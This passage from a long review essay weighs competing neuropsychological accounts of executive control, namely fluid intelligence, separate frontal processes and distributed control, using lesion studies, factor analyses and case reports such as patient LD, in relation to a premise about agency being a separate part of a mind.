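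Tschentscher, Mitchell and Duncan (2017), in *Fluid Intelligence Predicts Novel Rule Implementation in a Distributed Frontoparietal Control Network*, found a similar effect in a brain-imaging study. Their 36 participants memorised either two or four rules, each linking a shape to a picture they had to watch for. Only one rule applied at a time, so the moment-to-moment work was the same in both conditions. With four rules, people with lower fluid intelligence missed more of the pictures, and their multiple-demand network responded more weakly to the important ones. All 36 could recall every rule. They missed no more than a few per cent of the pictures, so the effect was much milder than failing to use a rule at all.

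Duncan and colleagues measured the strength of this link in a 2012 experiment. They gave 88 adults two tasks with five rules each and counted a rule as neglected if the person got less than a quarter of its trials right. People neglected 28% of the rules, and in 65% of those cases they could still state the rule afterwards. Performance on the rules correlated at 0.57 with Culture Fair IQ, and leaving out the rules that people had forgotten did not change this. Correcting for the unreliability of both measures would raise the correlation to 0.69. That is strong for psychology, but it would still leave about half of the variation in rule-following unexplained by Culture Fair scores. The result supports a close connection between fluid intelligence and control, but not the claim that they are the same thing.

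This kind of goal neglect also differs from what Shallice and Burgess saw. Duncan's participants mostly failed to set the goal up, in trials that lasted less than six seconds, and once they had started to follow the rule they kept to it. The man on the golf course presumably intended to go to his appointment. A theory of how people build a new program may not explain why someone with a good plan drops it an hour later.

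### Comparing people with the same fluid intelligence

If low fluid intelligence explains a patient's trouble with an executive test, the patient should do no worse than a healthy person with the same fluid intelligence. In 2010, Roca, Duncan and colleagues applied this idea to a set of tests.

Their first experiment compared 44 patients with frontal lesions, mostly from tumours and strokes, with 33 healthy people. Everyone took the Culture Fair, a verbal fluency test and the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. In the version they used, the cards differ in colour, shape and number of items, and the person has to discover by trial and error which feature to sort by. After six correct cards in a row, the examiner says that the rule has changed, and the person has to find the new one. The test ends after six stages or 48 cards.

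The researchers did not pair up individuals. They in effect fitted an equation to everyone's scores:

test score = *a* + *b* × (Culture Fair IQ) + *c* × (1 for a patient, 0 for a healthy person)

The number *c* is the gap that remains between a patient and a healthy person with the same Culture Fair IQ. If fluid intelligence explains the whole deficit, *c* should be close to zero.

A second experiment used the same method with 21 of the patients, 25 new healthy people and a wider range of tests. In the gambling task, people choose cards from four decks, two of which offer big wins but lose money in the long run. In Proverbs, they explain what three proverbs mean. In Faux Pas, they hear short stories and judge whether a character has said something hurtful without meaning to. In Go–No go, they tap when the examiner taps once and do nothing when the examiner taps twice. In the Hayling test,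 they complete a sentence with a word that doesn't fit, and in the Hotel task, they divide their time among five jobs.

| Test | Patients' average | Healthy average | Significant gap at equal Culture Fair IQ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card sorting (errors) | 12.9 | 8.0 | No |
| Verbal fluency (words) | 34.1 | 42.1 | No, but close (*p* = 0.07) |
| Gambling (safe minus risky choices) | −1.2 | 13.8 | No |
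| Hotel (seconds away from the best division of time) | 585 | 319 | Yes |
| Proverbs (out of 3) | 1.8 | 2.7 | Yes |
| Faux Pas (out of 20) | 17.5 | 19.1 | Yes |
| Go–No go (out of 3) | 2.5 | 2.9 | Yes |
| Hayling (out of 6) | 3.9 | 5.0 | Yes |

The result for card sorting is convincing. A rough calculation from the published averages and correlations suggests that lower fluid intelligence accounts for about four of the patients' five extra errors. By the same calculation, it accounts for only four or five of the eight words they fell short by on the fluency test. The fluency deficit therefore shrank by about half and was no longer statistically significant, but it did not vanish.

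The Hotel result matters most for the frontal lobe paradox because the Hotel task is based on the Six Elements Test, which Shallice and Burgess's patients failed. Hotel scores correlated at only 0.25 with Culture Fair scores, so even a perfect measure of fluid intelligence would probably not remove such a large gap. Roca and colleagues found that patients with more damage at the front of the right frontal lobe tended to do worse on the five tests in which a gap remained. They suggest that these tests all require people to step back from what they are doing and take another perspective. This idea is tentative and the sample was small, with only 15 patients taking Proverbs and the Hayling test. Still, Duncan's own group found a kind of frontal impairment that fluid intelligence doesn't explain.

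Roca and colleagues also tried to test a rival explanation of *g*, in which a fluid intelligence score is just the average of many separate abilities. Suppose there are only two, X and Y. A healthy person who scores 90 on both has an average of 90. A patient who used to score 100 on both and has lost 20 points on X also has an average of 90. The two have equal fluid intelligence scores, but the patient should be worse at X and better at Y. The researchers found no test on which patients did better. This is weaker evidence for a single process than it seems, because with ten abilities, a patient who had lost 20 points on one would be only 2 points better than the healthy person on each of the others, a difference that a study of this size would almost certainly miss. Roca and colleagues accept that what now looks like a single *g* may eventually split into components.

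### The dispute over verbal fluency

A London group that includes Shallice has repeatedly found that fluency problems remain after the correction for intelligence. Chan, MacPherson and colleagues (2018), in *The Influence of Fluid Intelligence, Executive Functions and Premorbid Intelligence on Memory*, gave fluency and Raven's tests to 39 frontal patients and 46 healthy people. The patients averaged 31 words and the healthy people 50. This difference remained highly significant after the correction, as did a smaller deficit on the Stroop test. Cipolotti, Molenberghs and colleagues (2020), in *Fluency and rule breaking behaviour in the frontal cortex*, tested another 53 frontal patients and again concluded that fluid intelligence did not explain the fluency problem. They list four earlier studies that support Duncan's explanation of fluency and one, from their own department, that does not.

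Differences between the patients may explain part of this disagreement. In the study by Roca and colleagues, only two patients in the left-sided group had much damage to the rear part of Broca's area, the speech region. In Chan's study, patients with left frontal damage did worse than those with right frontal damage on both fluency and the Stroop test, even at equal fluid intelligence. Some of the deficit that remains after correcting for fluid intelligence could therefore be a language problem rather than a control problem.

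That can't be the whole explanation, though. The 2020 study by Cipolotti and colleagues excluded people with serious language difficulties and included a drawing test, in which people joined dots to make as many different designs as they could. Patients did worse than healthy people when they had to alternate between filled and empty dots, and fluid intelligence did not explain this either. The study has a weakness, because about half the patients took Raven's test and the rest took the non-verbal part of the Wechsler scale. Combining two measures probably makes the correction for fluid intelligence less accurate, and an inaccurate correction tends to leave part of the deficit in place. This is unlikely to explain Chan's result, which used Raven's test alone and left a very large gap.

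### Does the network carry fluid intelligence?

Control and fluid intelligence could be closely related without the multiple-demand network being responsible for both. Woolgar, Parr and colleagues tested whether the network is responsible in *Fluid intelligence loss linked to restricted regions of damage*, a study of 80 patients with lesions in various parts of the cortex. Damage to each of the network's main regions predicted a loss of fluid intelligence, but damage outside them did not. This might explain why simple comparisons of frontal with non-frontal patients had given mixed results, since both groups include people whose lesions miss the network.

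The network's frontal regions lie next to regions that process language, so a lesion in one often extends into the other. In *The multiple-demand system but not the language system supports fluid intelligence*, Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues studied the same 80 patients again to separate the effects of damage to each system. They used brain scans of healthy people to estimate how likely each point in the brain was to belong to each system, then added up how much of each system a patient had lost. They estimated each patient's fluid intelligence before the lesion from their age and a reading test.

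Patients who had lost more of the multiple-demand network had lost more fluid intelligence, with a correlation of −0.30, while damage to the language system made no difference. After the researchers removed the effect of intelligence, verbal fluency was worse in patients with more damage to the language system and unrelated to damage to the multiple-demand network. This double dissociation is good evidence that people can lose problem-solving ability without losing language. However, damage to the multiple-demand network explains only about 9% of the differences between patients in how much fluid intelligence they lost. The study also left out people with obvious language disorders, and including them would have been a harder test.

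The largest study of the question gives less support to the idea that fluid intelligence depends on the multiple-demand network. Cipolotti and colleagues gave the 12-item form of Raven's test to 227 patients with damage to only one side of the brain and 165 healthy people. Healthy people averaged 8.7 and frontal patients 7.1. Patients with damage elsewhere averaged 8.1, which was not significantly different from the healthy group. Patients with right frontal damage did worst, averaging 6.5. Brain scans were available for 176 patients, and the 153 whose lesions affected the network did not do significantly worse than the 23 whose lesions missed it. The extent of damage to the network did not predict patients' scores either.

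These null results are less damaging to Duncan's theory than they appear. With only 23 people in one group, a true difference would have had to be around one and a half points for the comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting it. That is nearly as large as the whole gap between frontal patients and healthy people, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Its measure of extent is also a poor test of the theory, because it was the percentage of the lesion that fell inside the network, whereas Woolgar's group measured how much of the network the lesion destroyed. A lesion of 2 cubic centimetres entirely inside the network would score 100%, while one of 40 cubic centimetres that was half inside would score 50%, although it had destroyed ten times as much of the network.

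Cipolotti and colleagues write that their findings do not rule out Duncan's claim. When they examined each part of the network separately, damage to a part near the back of the right frontal lobe did predict lower scores.

The study by Cipolotti and colleagues does weaken the claim that the parietal part of the network matters as much as the frontal part. Woolgar and colleagues had found a strong relationship between network damage and fluid intelligence in only about ten parietal patients. Cipolotti's group found almost no relationship in 20 patients with parietal lesions. Both samples are too small to settle the matter, but the larger one doesn't support the claim. Cipolotti and colleagues also point out that among the 44 purely frontal patients in Woolgar's 2010 study, network damage no longer predicted a significant loss once the analysis controlled for damage outside the network.

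Other large studies also disagree on the location. Barbey, Colom and colleagues, in *An integrative architecture for general intelligence and executive function*, studied 182 patients and linked both general intelligence and executive function to a network mainly on the left side. This fits Duncan's idea that the two belong together, but Cipolotti's group found the opposite side to be important. The choice of test may partly explain the difference, since Barbey and colleagues used the Wechsler scale, which includes vocabulary. *A Meta-Analysis of Relationships between Measures of Wisconsin Card Sorting and Intelligence* mentions a study by Tranel and colleagues that found no link between frontal lesions and lower scores even on the Wechsler scale's matrix puzzles. Overall, there is fairly good evidence that frontal damage can reduce fluid intelligence, but mixed evidence that this particular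 network is responsible.

### Can a person reason well and lack control?

If control is fluid intelligence, nobody can be good at solving new problems and bad at controlling what they do. The supervisory view allows that combination, and premise 2 depends on it. On Duncan's view, a machine that could really reason about new problems would already have most of the control it needed, so a separate executive layer would add little. A machine without control would be worse at new problems than its knowledge suggested, much as the three patients with high Wechsler scores did badly on the Culture Fair test.

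Those three patients are also a problem for the theory. If their IQs fell 30 points from 126 to 130, they would still score 96 to 100, which is about average. Most people with average scores hold down jobs and run households without the difficulties that brought these patients to a clinic. Duncan could reply that the Culture Fair underestimates what they had lost, but then it would not be such a good measure of control. More probably, they had lost some fluid intelligence and something else as well. The Hotel results support this, since patients organised their time worse than healthy people with the same Culture Fair IQ.

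So the claim that control is fluid intelligence is too strong, but it is plausible that much of what looks like a specific loss of control after frontal damage is a loss of general problem-solving ability. Roca and colleagues in effect accept this weaker claim in their advice to clinicians. They recommend a test of fluid intelligence together with one or more tests of the problems it doesn't explain, and they suspect that these problems may be especially important in daily life.

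## The view that control is several separate processes

If frontal patients have lost something besides fluid intelligence, as Roca's results suggest, it may not be a single thing. Stuss writes that "there is no central executive." He and the neurologist Michael Alexander hold that several general-purpose processes, each in its own part of the frontal lobes, work together to produce control. The term "central executive" comes from Alan Baddeley's theory of short-term memory, but Baddeley also later looked for parts within it. *Developing the Concept of Working Memory* describes how he and two colleagues from Milan studied people with Alzheimer's disease to find out which executive components it had damaged. The patients' ability to coordinate two tasks was particularly reduced.

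On this view, premise 2 is at best half right. A person's capacity to act might well be separable from their knowledge, but it would not be a single part that is either present or missing.

### Three processes and the marks they leave

Card sorting and similar tests draw on many abilities at once, so a low score doesn't show which of them has failed. Stuss, Alexander and their colleagues started with very easy tasks, such as pressing a button when a shape appears, and made them harder one feature at a time. They expected damage to each process to leave its own pattern of slow responses and errors. *Organization of Executive Functions* (Vallesi, 2012) reviews the three processes that came out of this work.

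Energization gives extra activation to a process that is too weak to run on its own, for instance because the task is hard or the person is tired or bored. It depends on the superior medial region, the upper part of the frontal lobes' inner surface, which includes part of the anterior cingulate. Patients with damage there are slow to respond. In one experiment, they had to prepare for a target that appeared after a fixed wait. They were even slower when the wait was six or seven seconds instead of three or four, and a warning signal did not speed them up. They seem to have had trouble getting ready and staying ready.

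Task setting means forming or selecting the rule that links what a person sees to what they should do, and suppressing rules that don't apply. It depends mainly on the left outer side of the prefrontal cortex. Patients with damage there respond at a normal speed but make mistakes while a task is new. In a task with five possible responses, they made more errors than normal in the first 100 trials but not in the next 400.

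Monitoring means checking over time whether behaviour still fits the task and the surroundings. Stuss and Alexander assign it to the right outer side. The pattern that identifies it is less obvious, and involves waits that vary at random. Suppose a target is equally likely to appear after one, two or three seconds. The chance that it appears at a given moment, if it has not appeared already, is

chance now = P(now) / P(now or later)

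When a signal is equally likely to come after one, two or three seconds, the chance that it comes at one second is one in three. If it hasn't come by then, the chance at two seconds is one in two, and if it still hasn't come, it is certain to come at three. Healthy people learn this and respond faster after longer waits. Patients with damage to the right side of the frontal lobes speed up much less. Magnetic stimulation of the same region in healthy people also supports the link between the region and this effect. Four-year-olds, whose prefrontal cortex is immature, don't show the effect.

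These processes don't match the four components of agency exactly. Energization is close to initiative, but it also covers keeping going. Stuss does not count it as executive in the strict sense. Monitoring has the same name in both lists. Task setting is part of what Duncan's control programs do, and Stuss doesn't list planning or goal maintenance separately. He adds a function at the frontal pole, which he describes as integrating the others.

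### Testing the division on one task

*Multiple effects of prefrontal lesions on task-switching* (Shallice, Stuss and colleagues, 2008) compared 41 patients with frontal lesions to 38 healthy people. A red circle appeared in one of the four panes of a square window, and a cue told the person to report either its vertical position (upper or lower) or its horizontal position (left or right). Both questions used the same two buttons, and a circle at the top right required one button for vertical position and the other for horizontal. The cue came either 1.5 seconds or 0.2 seconds before the circle.

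The ten patients with superior medial damage were about a quarter of a second slower than healthy people when the question stayed the same, and about a second slower when it could change. A change of question slowed them by more than 400 milliseconds, compared with about 120 for healthy people. This difference was no longer significant when the researchers divided the delay by each person's overall speed, so it may reflect general slowness rather than a specific difficulty with switching. The patients were slow at everything, as the energization account predicts.

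The 11 patients with left lateral damage showed the pattern for task setting. A companion review, *Mapping task switching in frontal cortex through neuropsychological group studies* (Shallice, Stuss and colleagues, 2008), reports that these patients' error rate was more than double that of healthy people in the first half of the experiment and almost normal in the second. The other group was slow, while these patients made early mistakes at full speed. A single measure of overall impairment would have missed this difference.

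Lesion size complicates the comparison. Superior medial lesions averaged 4.7% of the brain, compared with 1.1% for left lateral lesions. Size is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because patients with damage lower on the inner surface had lesions twice as large as the left lateral group's and were not slow. But they made three to five times as many errors as healthy people, early and late. The companion review suggests that they may have cared less about making mistakes, which would be a problem of emotion rather than of any of the three processes.

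The study does not support the third process. Only six patients had right lateral damage, and they performed normally. But Adam Aron and colleagues had earlier given a similar task to 36 frontal patients, and their right frontal group made nearly three times as many errors as healthy people on switch trials. Shallice and colleagues suggest that Aron's patients failed to notice that a switch was due, which would be a monitoring failure. That could be right, but they would also have to explain why their own right lateral patients noticed.

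The signatures are not always distinct, either. *Anterior attentional system efficacy in Parkinson's disease* (2025) looked for them in people with Parkinson's. Those who also had dementia showed signs of both monitoring and task-setting failure, and their monitoring problem appeared in a simple task but not in a harder one. Parkinson's affects too much of the brain for these results to show where each process is located, but they suggest that we can't always tell from a pattern of errors which process has failed.

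Vallesi describes prefrontal regions as relatively specialised but overlapping in what they do, and he says explicitly that he is not proposing all-or-none modules. This claim is weaker than the slogan that there is no central executive might suggest, and it is easier to reconcile with Duncan's network.

### What correlations among healthy people can show

In 2000, Akira Miyake, Naomi Friedman and colleagues studied the same question without patients, by giving 137 young adults nine tasks, three for each of three supposed functions. Shifting is moving between tasks, such as judging a number on one trial and a letter on the next. Updating is replacing old information in memory, as when someone has to keep repeating the last four letters of a growing list. Inhibition is holding back a strong response, such as a button press the person has already begun to prepare.

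A score on any one task is a poor measure of a function because it also depends on how well someone reads letters or presses buttons. Miyake's group therefore used factor analysis, which estimates what several tasks have in common. Their equation has the same form as Spearman's but replaces *g* with a separate factor for each of the three functions. According to *Binet's Error*, the correlations between the three factors ranged from 0.42 to 0.63, but a model with three separate factors fitted the data better than one that merged them. Squaring these correlations shows that any two factors shared roughly 18 to 40% of their variation.

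Miyake and Friedman call this pattern unity and diversity, and they later changed their model to show both. *Bilingual advantages in executive functioning* describes the newer version, in which one common factor contributes to all nine tasks, and shifting and updating each have an additional factor of their own. Inhibition has no separate factor because the common factor already accounts for it. *The contribution of latent factors of executive functioning to mind wandering* notes that several other studies have also failed to find a separate inhibition factor, although dozens have tended to support the original three factors.

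The common factor is a problem for the view that control is only a set of parts. *Executive Functions and Impulsivity as Transdiagnostic Correlates of Psychopathology in Childhood* reports Miyake and Friedman's suggestion that this factor reflects the ability to form goals, maintain them and use them to guide behaviour despite distraction. That ability is very close to goal maintenance, and it sounds rather like a central executive.

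But a factor is a pattern in how people differ, and it may not correspond to a single mechanism. Among cars, for example, powerful engines probably go with good brakes because expensive cars have both. A factor analysis would find a common "quality" factor, even though no part of the car corresponds to it and the engine and brakes are separate parts that can fail independently.

The same correlations can have different causes. Suppose shifting, updating and inhibition all correlate with one another at 0.49. A common factor with a loading of 0.7 on each would reproduce this exactly, since 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. A single control process could produce such a factor, but so could good health, or tasks that overlap in what they require. Alexander, Ryan and colleagues (2012; a different Alexander) favour the last explanation in *Characterizing cognitive aging in humans with links to animal models*.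 They point out that even a simple switching task may need updating, monitoring and inhibition, so the correlations may not come from an overriding executive process.

Factor analysis can also miss a part completely. If a part works well in everyone in the sample, it produces no differences between people and therefore no factor. Initiative could easily be missed this way. In these tasks, the experimenter explains what to do and something on the screen prompts each response, so a student hardly needs any initiative to do well.

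The method can rule out some simple theories. If control were a single quantity, the three factors should have correlated almost perfectly, and they did not. The results from healthy people therefore count against the idea that executive ability is only one thing, but they are consistent with a large shared component.

### Remembering the rules, planning and following the plan

For agency, it is more useful to ask whether the steps of an everyday project can fail separately. *The cognitive and neuroanatomical correlates of multitasking* (Burgess, 2000) studied 60 people with brain lesions and 60 healthy people of similar age and IQ. They did the Greenwich test, which is described in *Multitasking* (Logie, Trawley and Law). The person has to switch between sorting beads, sorting out tangled lines on paper and building something from Meccano, while following rules. Burgess measured separately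 how well people learned and remembered the rules, how good their plan was, how closely they followed it, and whether they could say afterwards what they had done.

| Damaged area | What suffered |
|---|---|
| Left posterior cingulate and nearby white matter | Every measure except planning |
| Around the left anterior cingulate | Remembering the rules after a delay |
| Left frontal pole and the inner surface near it | Keeping to the rules and switching tasks |
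| Right outer prefrontal cortex | Planning |

Burgess then fitted a three-component statistical model in which retrospective memory (memory for the rules and for what one has done) contributes to both planning and prospective memory (remembering to carry out an intention later). Patients with damage near the frontal pole had trouble mainly with prospective memory. Volle, Gonen-Yaacovi and colleagues (2011), in *The role of rostral prefrontal cortex in prospective memory*, quote Burgess's conclusion that these patients "did not do what they intended to do", although they could learn the rules, make a plan and say what they should have done.

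This is the frontal lobe paradox with most alternative explanations ruled out. The evidence that planning is a separate component is weaker. Burgess had only one measure of planning, and Logie and colleagues note that it did not reliably contribute to the model. Burgess kept it in the model because of the lesion results.

Logie and colleagues tested the model on 165 students, who had eight minutes to run eight errands in a virtual building. Students who followed the plan they had made beforehand scored higher than those who changed it, whether the plan was efficient or poor. This fits the idea that following a plan is a different skill from making one. But some students may have changed their plans because they were already doing badly, so the result doesn't prove that following the plan caused the better scores.

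To look more closely at how an intention gets lost, Volle and colleagues asked 45 people with lesions to compare pairs of words or pictures on a screen. They also had to press the space bar, either whenever an animal appeared or every 30 seconds, with a stopwatch they could check whenever they liked in the 30-second version. People with damage at the right frontal pole had trouble only with the 30-second version. A failure of goal maintenance should produce this pattern, because an animal on the screen is a reminder to press the bar, but nothing on the screen shows that 30 seconds have passed. However, the same patients were also poor at estimating time, which might explain the result even if they kept the intention in mind. Only eight of the 45 people had damage at the frontal pole.

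*Prospective Memory Impairment and Executive Dysfunction in Prefrontal Lobe Damaged Patients* describes a patient, V.B., who failed to carry out intentions whether the signal was a time or an event, even when he only had to follow instructions. Yet he did well on tests of planning, shifting and working memory. His case makes it harder to argue that people forget their intentions only because a complicated task overloads them.

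There is reasonable evidence that people can plan and still fail to act on the plan, but studies disagree about which brain regions are involved. Burgess linked this failure to the left frontal pole, while Volle's group linked it to the right. Burgess also placed planning on the outer side of the right frontal lobe, where Stuss places monitoring. A brain-imaging study that Vallesi cites may partly reconcile these findings. In that study, working out the order of goals in a puzzle engaged the left side, while searching further ahead engaged the right. "Planning" may therefore refer to more than one component.

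### People who do not start

All these patients at least began the tasks. Abulia is a loss of the drive to act, speak or think, and akinetic mutism is its extreme form. Hoffmann (2013), in *The Human Frontal Lobes and Frontal Network Systems*, links both to a circuit that runs from the anterior cingulate through the basal ganglia and the thalamus (a relay deep in the brain) and back to the cortex.

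According to *Neurobehavioral Initiation and Motivation Problems After Acquired Brain Injury*, people with milder problems often talk about their plans and know what they want to do, but lack the drive to begin. Some can act when another person tells them to.

This contrast is sharpest in the auto-activation deficit, also called loss of psychic self-activation, which typically follows damage to the basal ganglia on both sides. *Exploration Deficits Under Ecological Conditions as a Marker of Apathy* describes patients who stay in the same place all day without speaking or doing anything on their own initiative. Outside stimulation can partly and temporarily reverse this.

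Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues (2019), in *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation*, followed one such patient, LD, for three years. He was a 26-year-old kitchen aide whose circulation had failed after a heroin overdose. When he woke from a 15-day coma, he did not speak or start any activity unless someone stimulated him. He answered questions, acknowledged that he was ill and could briefly raise his faint voice when asked. He said his mind felt completely empty. Scans showed damage to the basal ganglia on both sides of the brain, mostly in their upper part.

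*Cognitive, Emotional, and Auto-Activation Dimensions of Apathy in Parkinson's Disease* describes a proposal by Richard Levy and Bruno Dubois that may explain why a question helps someone who can't start by himself. The basal ganglia normally amplify the signal that selects a thought or action and pass it on to the prefrontal cortex. After damage, the person's internally generated signal is too weak, but a question or command presumably provides a stronger one. The proposal is similar to energization, and it also fits the supervisory model, in which an action starts only when its activation passes a threshold.

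### Do drive and planning doubly dissociate?

LD recovered much of his drive. Three years after the overdose, he chose films to watch, went shopping regularly and reported that he was dreaming again. His scores for loss of drive and emotional indifference improved by about 75% between the assessments at 15 and 36 months. But he still had significant difficulty planning and carrying out more complex actions, and depended on other people for them.

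Riveros and colleagues describe his executive problems as stable, apart from small gains, but his scores seem to have improved somewhat more than that. In the same period, he went from three words to nine on a fluency test (healthy average 16) and from 16 to 29 on the hardest part of the Stroop test (healthy average 45). He was still clearly impaired, so drive and executive ability did recover to different degrees, but the contrast is weaker than it would be if only drive had recovered.

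LD's results are also hard to explain under the theory that control is fluid intelligence. He scored 99 and then 92 on Raven's matrices, where 100 is average, but completed only two and then three categories in a card sorting test where healthy people complete about five. This is not what the theory predicts, but a single patient with widespread damage can't overturn the group results on card sorting.

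A double dissociation also requires patients who have each problem without the other. Riveros and colleagues cite a patient who had the behavioural disorder without executive problems after damage to both sides of the lower pallidum, part of the basal ganglia. Another patient, with damage to both sides of the upper pallidum, had executive problems but kept self-activation. In a third case, damage to the lower pallidum led to low energy, loss of pleasure and other symptoms of severe depression, but executive functions stayed intact.

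These cases fit a division between a lower circuit for motivation and an upper one for cognition, but there are very few of them and they come from separate reports. Some patients have both problems, which is consistent with this division because a large or badly placed lesion can damage both circuits. *Disrupted Auto-Activation, Dysexecutive and Confabulating Syndrome* (De Witte, Engelborghs and colleagues, 2008) describes one such patient, who had strokes in the thalamus and basal ganglia.

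The evidence supports a double dissociation between drive and executive ability in general. It is weaker for planning, because the test results reported for LD come mostly from fluency, sorting and similar tasks. Still, there is stronger evidence that initiative is separate from the rest than there is for any of the other three components.

### Mapping and stimulating the will to act

Ryan Darby and colleagues mapped scattered lesions in people with impaired volition, or drive to act, and found that the lesions shared a connection to the anterior cingulate. The feeling that an action is one's own seems to depend on a different network. In alien limb syndrome, a person's hand makes movements that they don't experience as intended. *Alien limb syndrome* reports that lesions can cause this by disrupting a network centred on the precuneus, on the inner surface of the parietal lobe.

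The loss of drive is not always permanent. *The collapse of the wave function as the mediator of free will*, a speculative paper about quantum physics, cites patients who developed akinetic mutism after surgeons removed the supplementary motor area, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes that helps to prepare movements. The patients recovered within 11 days to three months, so either the area was not essential or other regions took over its function.

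*Lesions of anterior cingulate cortex disrupt an electrophysiological signature of goal completion* (Oerlemans, Alejandro and colleagues, 2026) reports brain recordings from 68 stroke patients playing a guessing game in a virtual maze. About 0.3 seconds after feedback, the brain normally responds differently to success and failure. In six patients with damage towards the back of the right anterior cingulate, this difference averaged only 0.05 microvolts, compared with 0.81 in the others. The study links the region to recognising that a goal has been reached, which could matter for staying motivated. It did not test whether these six patients had trouble starting or persisting, and a search across the whole frontal lobe found no significant effect.

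In principle, electrical stimulation can show what happens when a brain region becomes more active. In 2013, Josef Parvizi and colleagues stimulated the middle part of the cingulate in two people with epilepsy who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. Both reported expecting a challenge and feeling determined to overcome it, which Parvizi's group called "the will to persevere."

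This result rests on what two people said they felt. Neither had to persevere at anything, and a feeling of determination doesn't supply a goal or a plan. Stimulating the same general area can also have nearly the opposite effect. *Switch-Off response to mid-cingulate cortex stimulation*, a 2025 case report, describes a patient who became less alert and moved less. The cingulate clearly has something to do with volition, but the current can excite or disrupt a whole network, so these cases don't show that the cingulate works as a switch for volition.

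### Why are clean double dissociations rare?

Duncan's group objects more generally to dividing control into parts. If the parts were separate, neuropsychologists should often find double dissociations between executive tests. After decades of testing, strong examples are rare. More often, patients do somewhat badly on many tests, which is what damage to a shared process would produce.

Defenders of separate processes can reply that each test draws on several processes at once, which makes them hard to tell apart. Suppose test A depends 60% on task setting and 40% on monitoring, and test B depends 40% on task setting and 60% on monitoring. A patient who loses 50 points of task setting drops 30 points on A and 20 on B. Another who loses 50 points of monitoring drops 20 on A and 30 on B. Both patients do badly on both tests, although each has damage to only one process. Lesions also rarely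 follow the boundaries between brain regions, which makes separate processes even harder to detect.

This reply is plausible, but if researchers can blame every missing dissociation on impure tests, the theory becomes very hard to refute. It therefore needs evidence that simpler measures do dissociate, and there is some. In the task-switching study, patients with superior medial damage were slow, while those with left lateral damage made early errors at normal speed. Vallesi also describes a study by Carlo Reverberi and colleagues that used the Brixton test, a spatial test similar to card sorting. Patients with left frontal damage had trouble discovering the rules, while those with right frontal damage made more capture errors, in which an inappropriate response takes over. Because both groups did the same test with the same material, a difference between verbal and spatial tasks can't explain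 this result.

However, these are differences between groups, not the strong dissociations that Duncan and his colleagues ask for. They show that damage in different places impairs control in different ways, but not that the processes can run independently. The two views may also be closer than they appear, since Stuss's processes "act in concert" and Duncan's single process assembles a program out of several kinds of work.

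This is not enough to support premise 2, which treats agency as one part. Initiative is the component that separates most clearly from the others, but LD's case shows that it adds little by itself. When his drive returned, he could choose a film and go to the shops, but he still needed help with anything that took much planning.

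## The view that control is spread across the whole system

The supervisory system, the multiple-demand network and Stuss's three processes all place control in one or more parts of the brain. On the fourth view, goal-directed behaviour comes from perception, memory, language, habit and movement working together, and no part is dedicated to directing them. The Transmitter's *NeuroAI and the hidden complexity of agency* argues that the hard part of understanding agency may be the way many competing objectives work together, and that engineers can't expect to produce agency simply by combining modules for perception, planning and action. Its main support is the history of computer vision, where researchers spent decades on separate tricks such as detecting edges and ended up with brittle systems. This history is a reasonable warning to engineers but weak evidence about brains.

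### Three meanings of "distributed"

Suppose a restaurant gets every dish to the table on time, and someone says the timing is "distributed" among the staff. They might mean that the cooks, the waiters and the dishwasher all contribute to it. They might mean that any one of them could stay home and the others would still get the food out on time. Or they might mean that timing is nobody's job and comes from each person reacting to the others, so it can't be described separately from the cooking and serving.

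People make the same three claims about control in the brain, often without separating them:

- many regions take part in control
- no region is necessary for control
- control has no description separate from the rest of what the brain does.

Premise 2, that agency is a separate part of a mind, can be true even if many regions take part in control, because a separate part can be spread across regions, like the network that Darby's group traced. If no region were necessary, a lesion in one region should do little lasting harm. Some patients did recover after losing the supplementary motor area, but LD's difficulty with complex actions lasted for years. Only the claim that control has no separate description directly contradicts premise 2.

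### Three new tasks and no common cause

Smith, Pinasco and colleagues (2022), in *Fluid intelligence and naturalistic task impairments after focal brain lesions*, studied why patients fail at lifelike tasks. The team includes Duncan and Roca, so the study did not come from opponents of the fluid intelligence view. They tested 32 people with long-standing damage to a limited part of the brain, mostly from tumours and strokes, and 30 people without brain damage. The damage could be anywhere in the cortex, and in 14 patients it was only in the frontal lobes.

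One task was a shorter version of the Hotel task, with nine minutes for three sorting jobs. Participants could check the time whenever they wanted by turning round a clock that faced away from them. The score is the total number of seconds by which a person's time on each job differs from three minutes. Someone who spends five minutes on the first job, three on the second and one on the third scores 240, because they are 120 seconds over on the first and 120 under on the last.

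In the Situations task, people read 12 short stories about everyday life. After each story, they answered three questions, about social judgement, emotion and a practical decision. Each question had a best answer, a plausible but worse answer and a very wrong answer.

Smith's group designed the third task, Switch Time, to test whether patients fail the Hotel task because they become so absorbed in one job that they forget to move on. A screen showed a picture next to a word with a missing letter. People had to decide either whether the pictured object would fit in a shoebox or whether an "a" would complete the word, depending on which corners of a blue square were slightly rounded. They made the same type of decision 4, 6 or 12 times in a row before the square changed. The score is how much worse they handled a change after 12 decisions than after 4.

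| Measure | Patients | Healthy people | Significant gap at equal Culture Fair IQ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel (seconds off target) | 335 | 158 | Yes |
| Situations (wrong answers) | 17% | 12% | Yes |
| Situations (seconds per correct answer) | 10.5 | 7.0 | Yes |
| Switch Time (extra errors after a long run) | 8 points | 2 points | No |
| Switch Time (extra seconds after a long run) | 0.66 | 0.00 | Yes |

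The patients' average Culture Fair IQ was 96 and the healthy group's was 107, but adjusting for this did not remove any significant gap between the groups. The difference in extra errors on Switch Time was not significant before the adjustment. So the Hotel result from 2010 held up, and two quite different tasks produced the same result.

The location of the damage did not explain the failures either. Patients with more damage to the multiple-demand network had lower Culture Fair scores (a correlation of −0.53), but this damage did not significantly predict any score on the three new tasks. Smith's group had also suspected the default mode network, a set of regions typically more active when people rest, let their minds wander or imagine a scene than when they concentrate on a task. It might keep track of the wider situation while a person works on a detail, and part of it lies near the front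 of the frontal lobes, where Roca had linked damage to poor Hotel scores. But damage to this network had correlations close to zero with all five scores, from −0.15 to 0.09.

The patients who did badly on one task mostly did not do badly on the others, although they should have if one faulty controller were behind all these failures. Only one of the ten correlations between the five scores was significant, the one between slow answers to the stories and slow switching. The six patients who did worst overall relative to their IQ had damage in scattered places on both sides of the brain.

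### Many places to fail

Smith and colleagues conclude that lifelike tasks may not need any special control process. These tasks combine so many ordinary processes that almost any damage can disrupt them. The Hotel task, for example, requires a person to read, sort, remember the instructions, keep track of time and decide when to stop. One patient might run over time because he reads slowly, and another because she forgets to check the clock.

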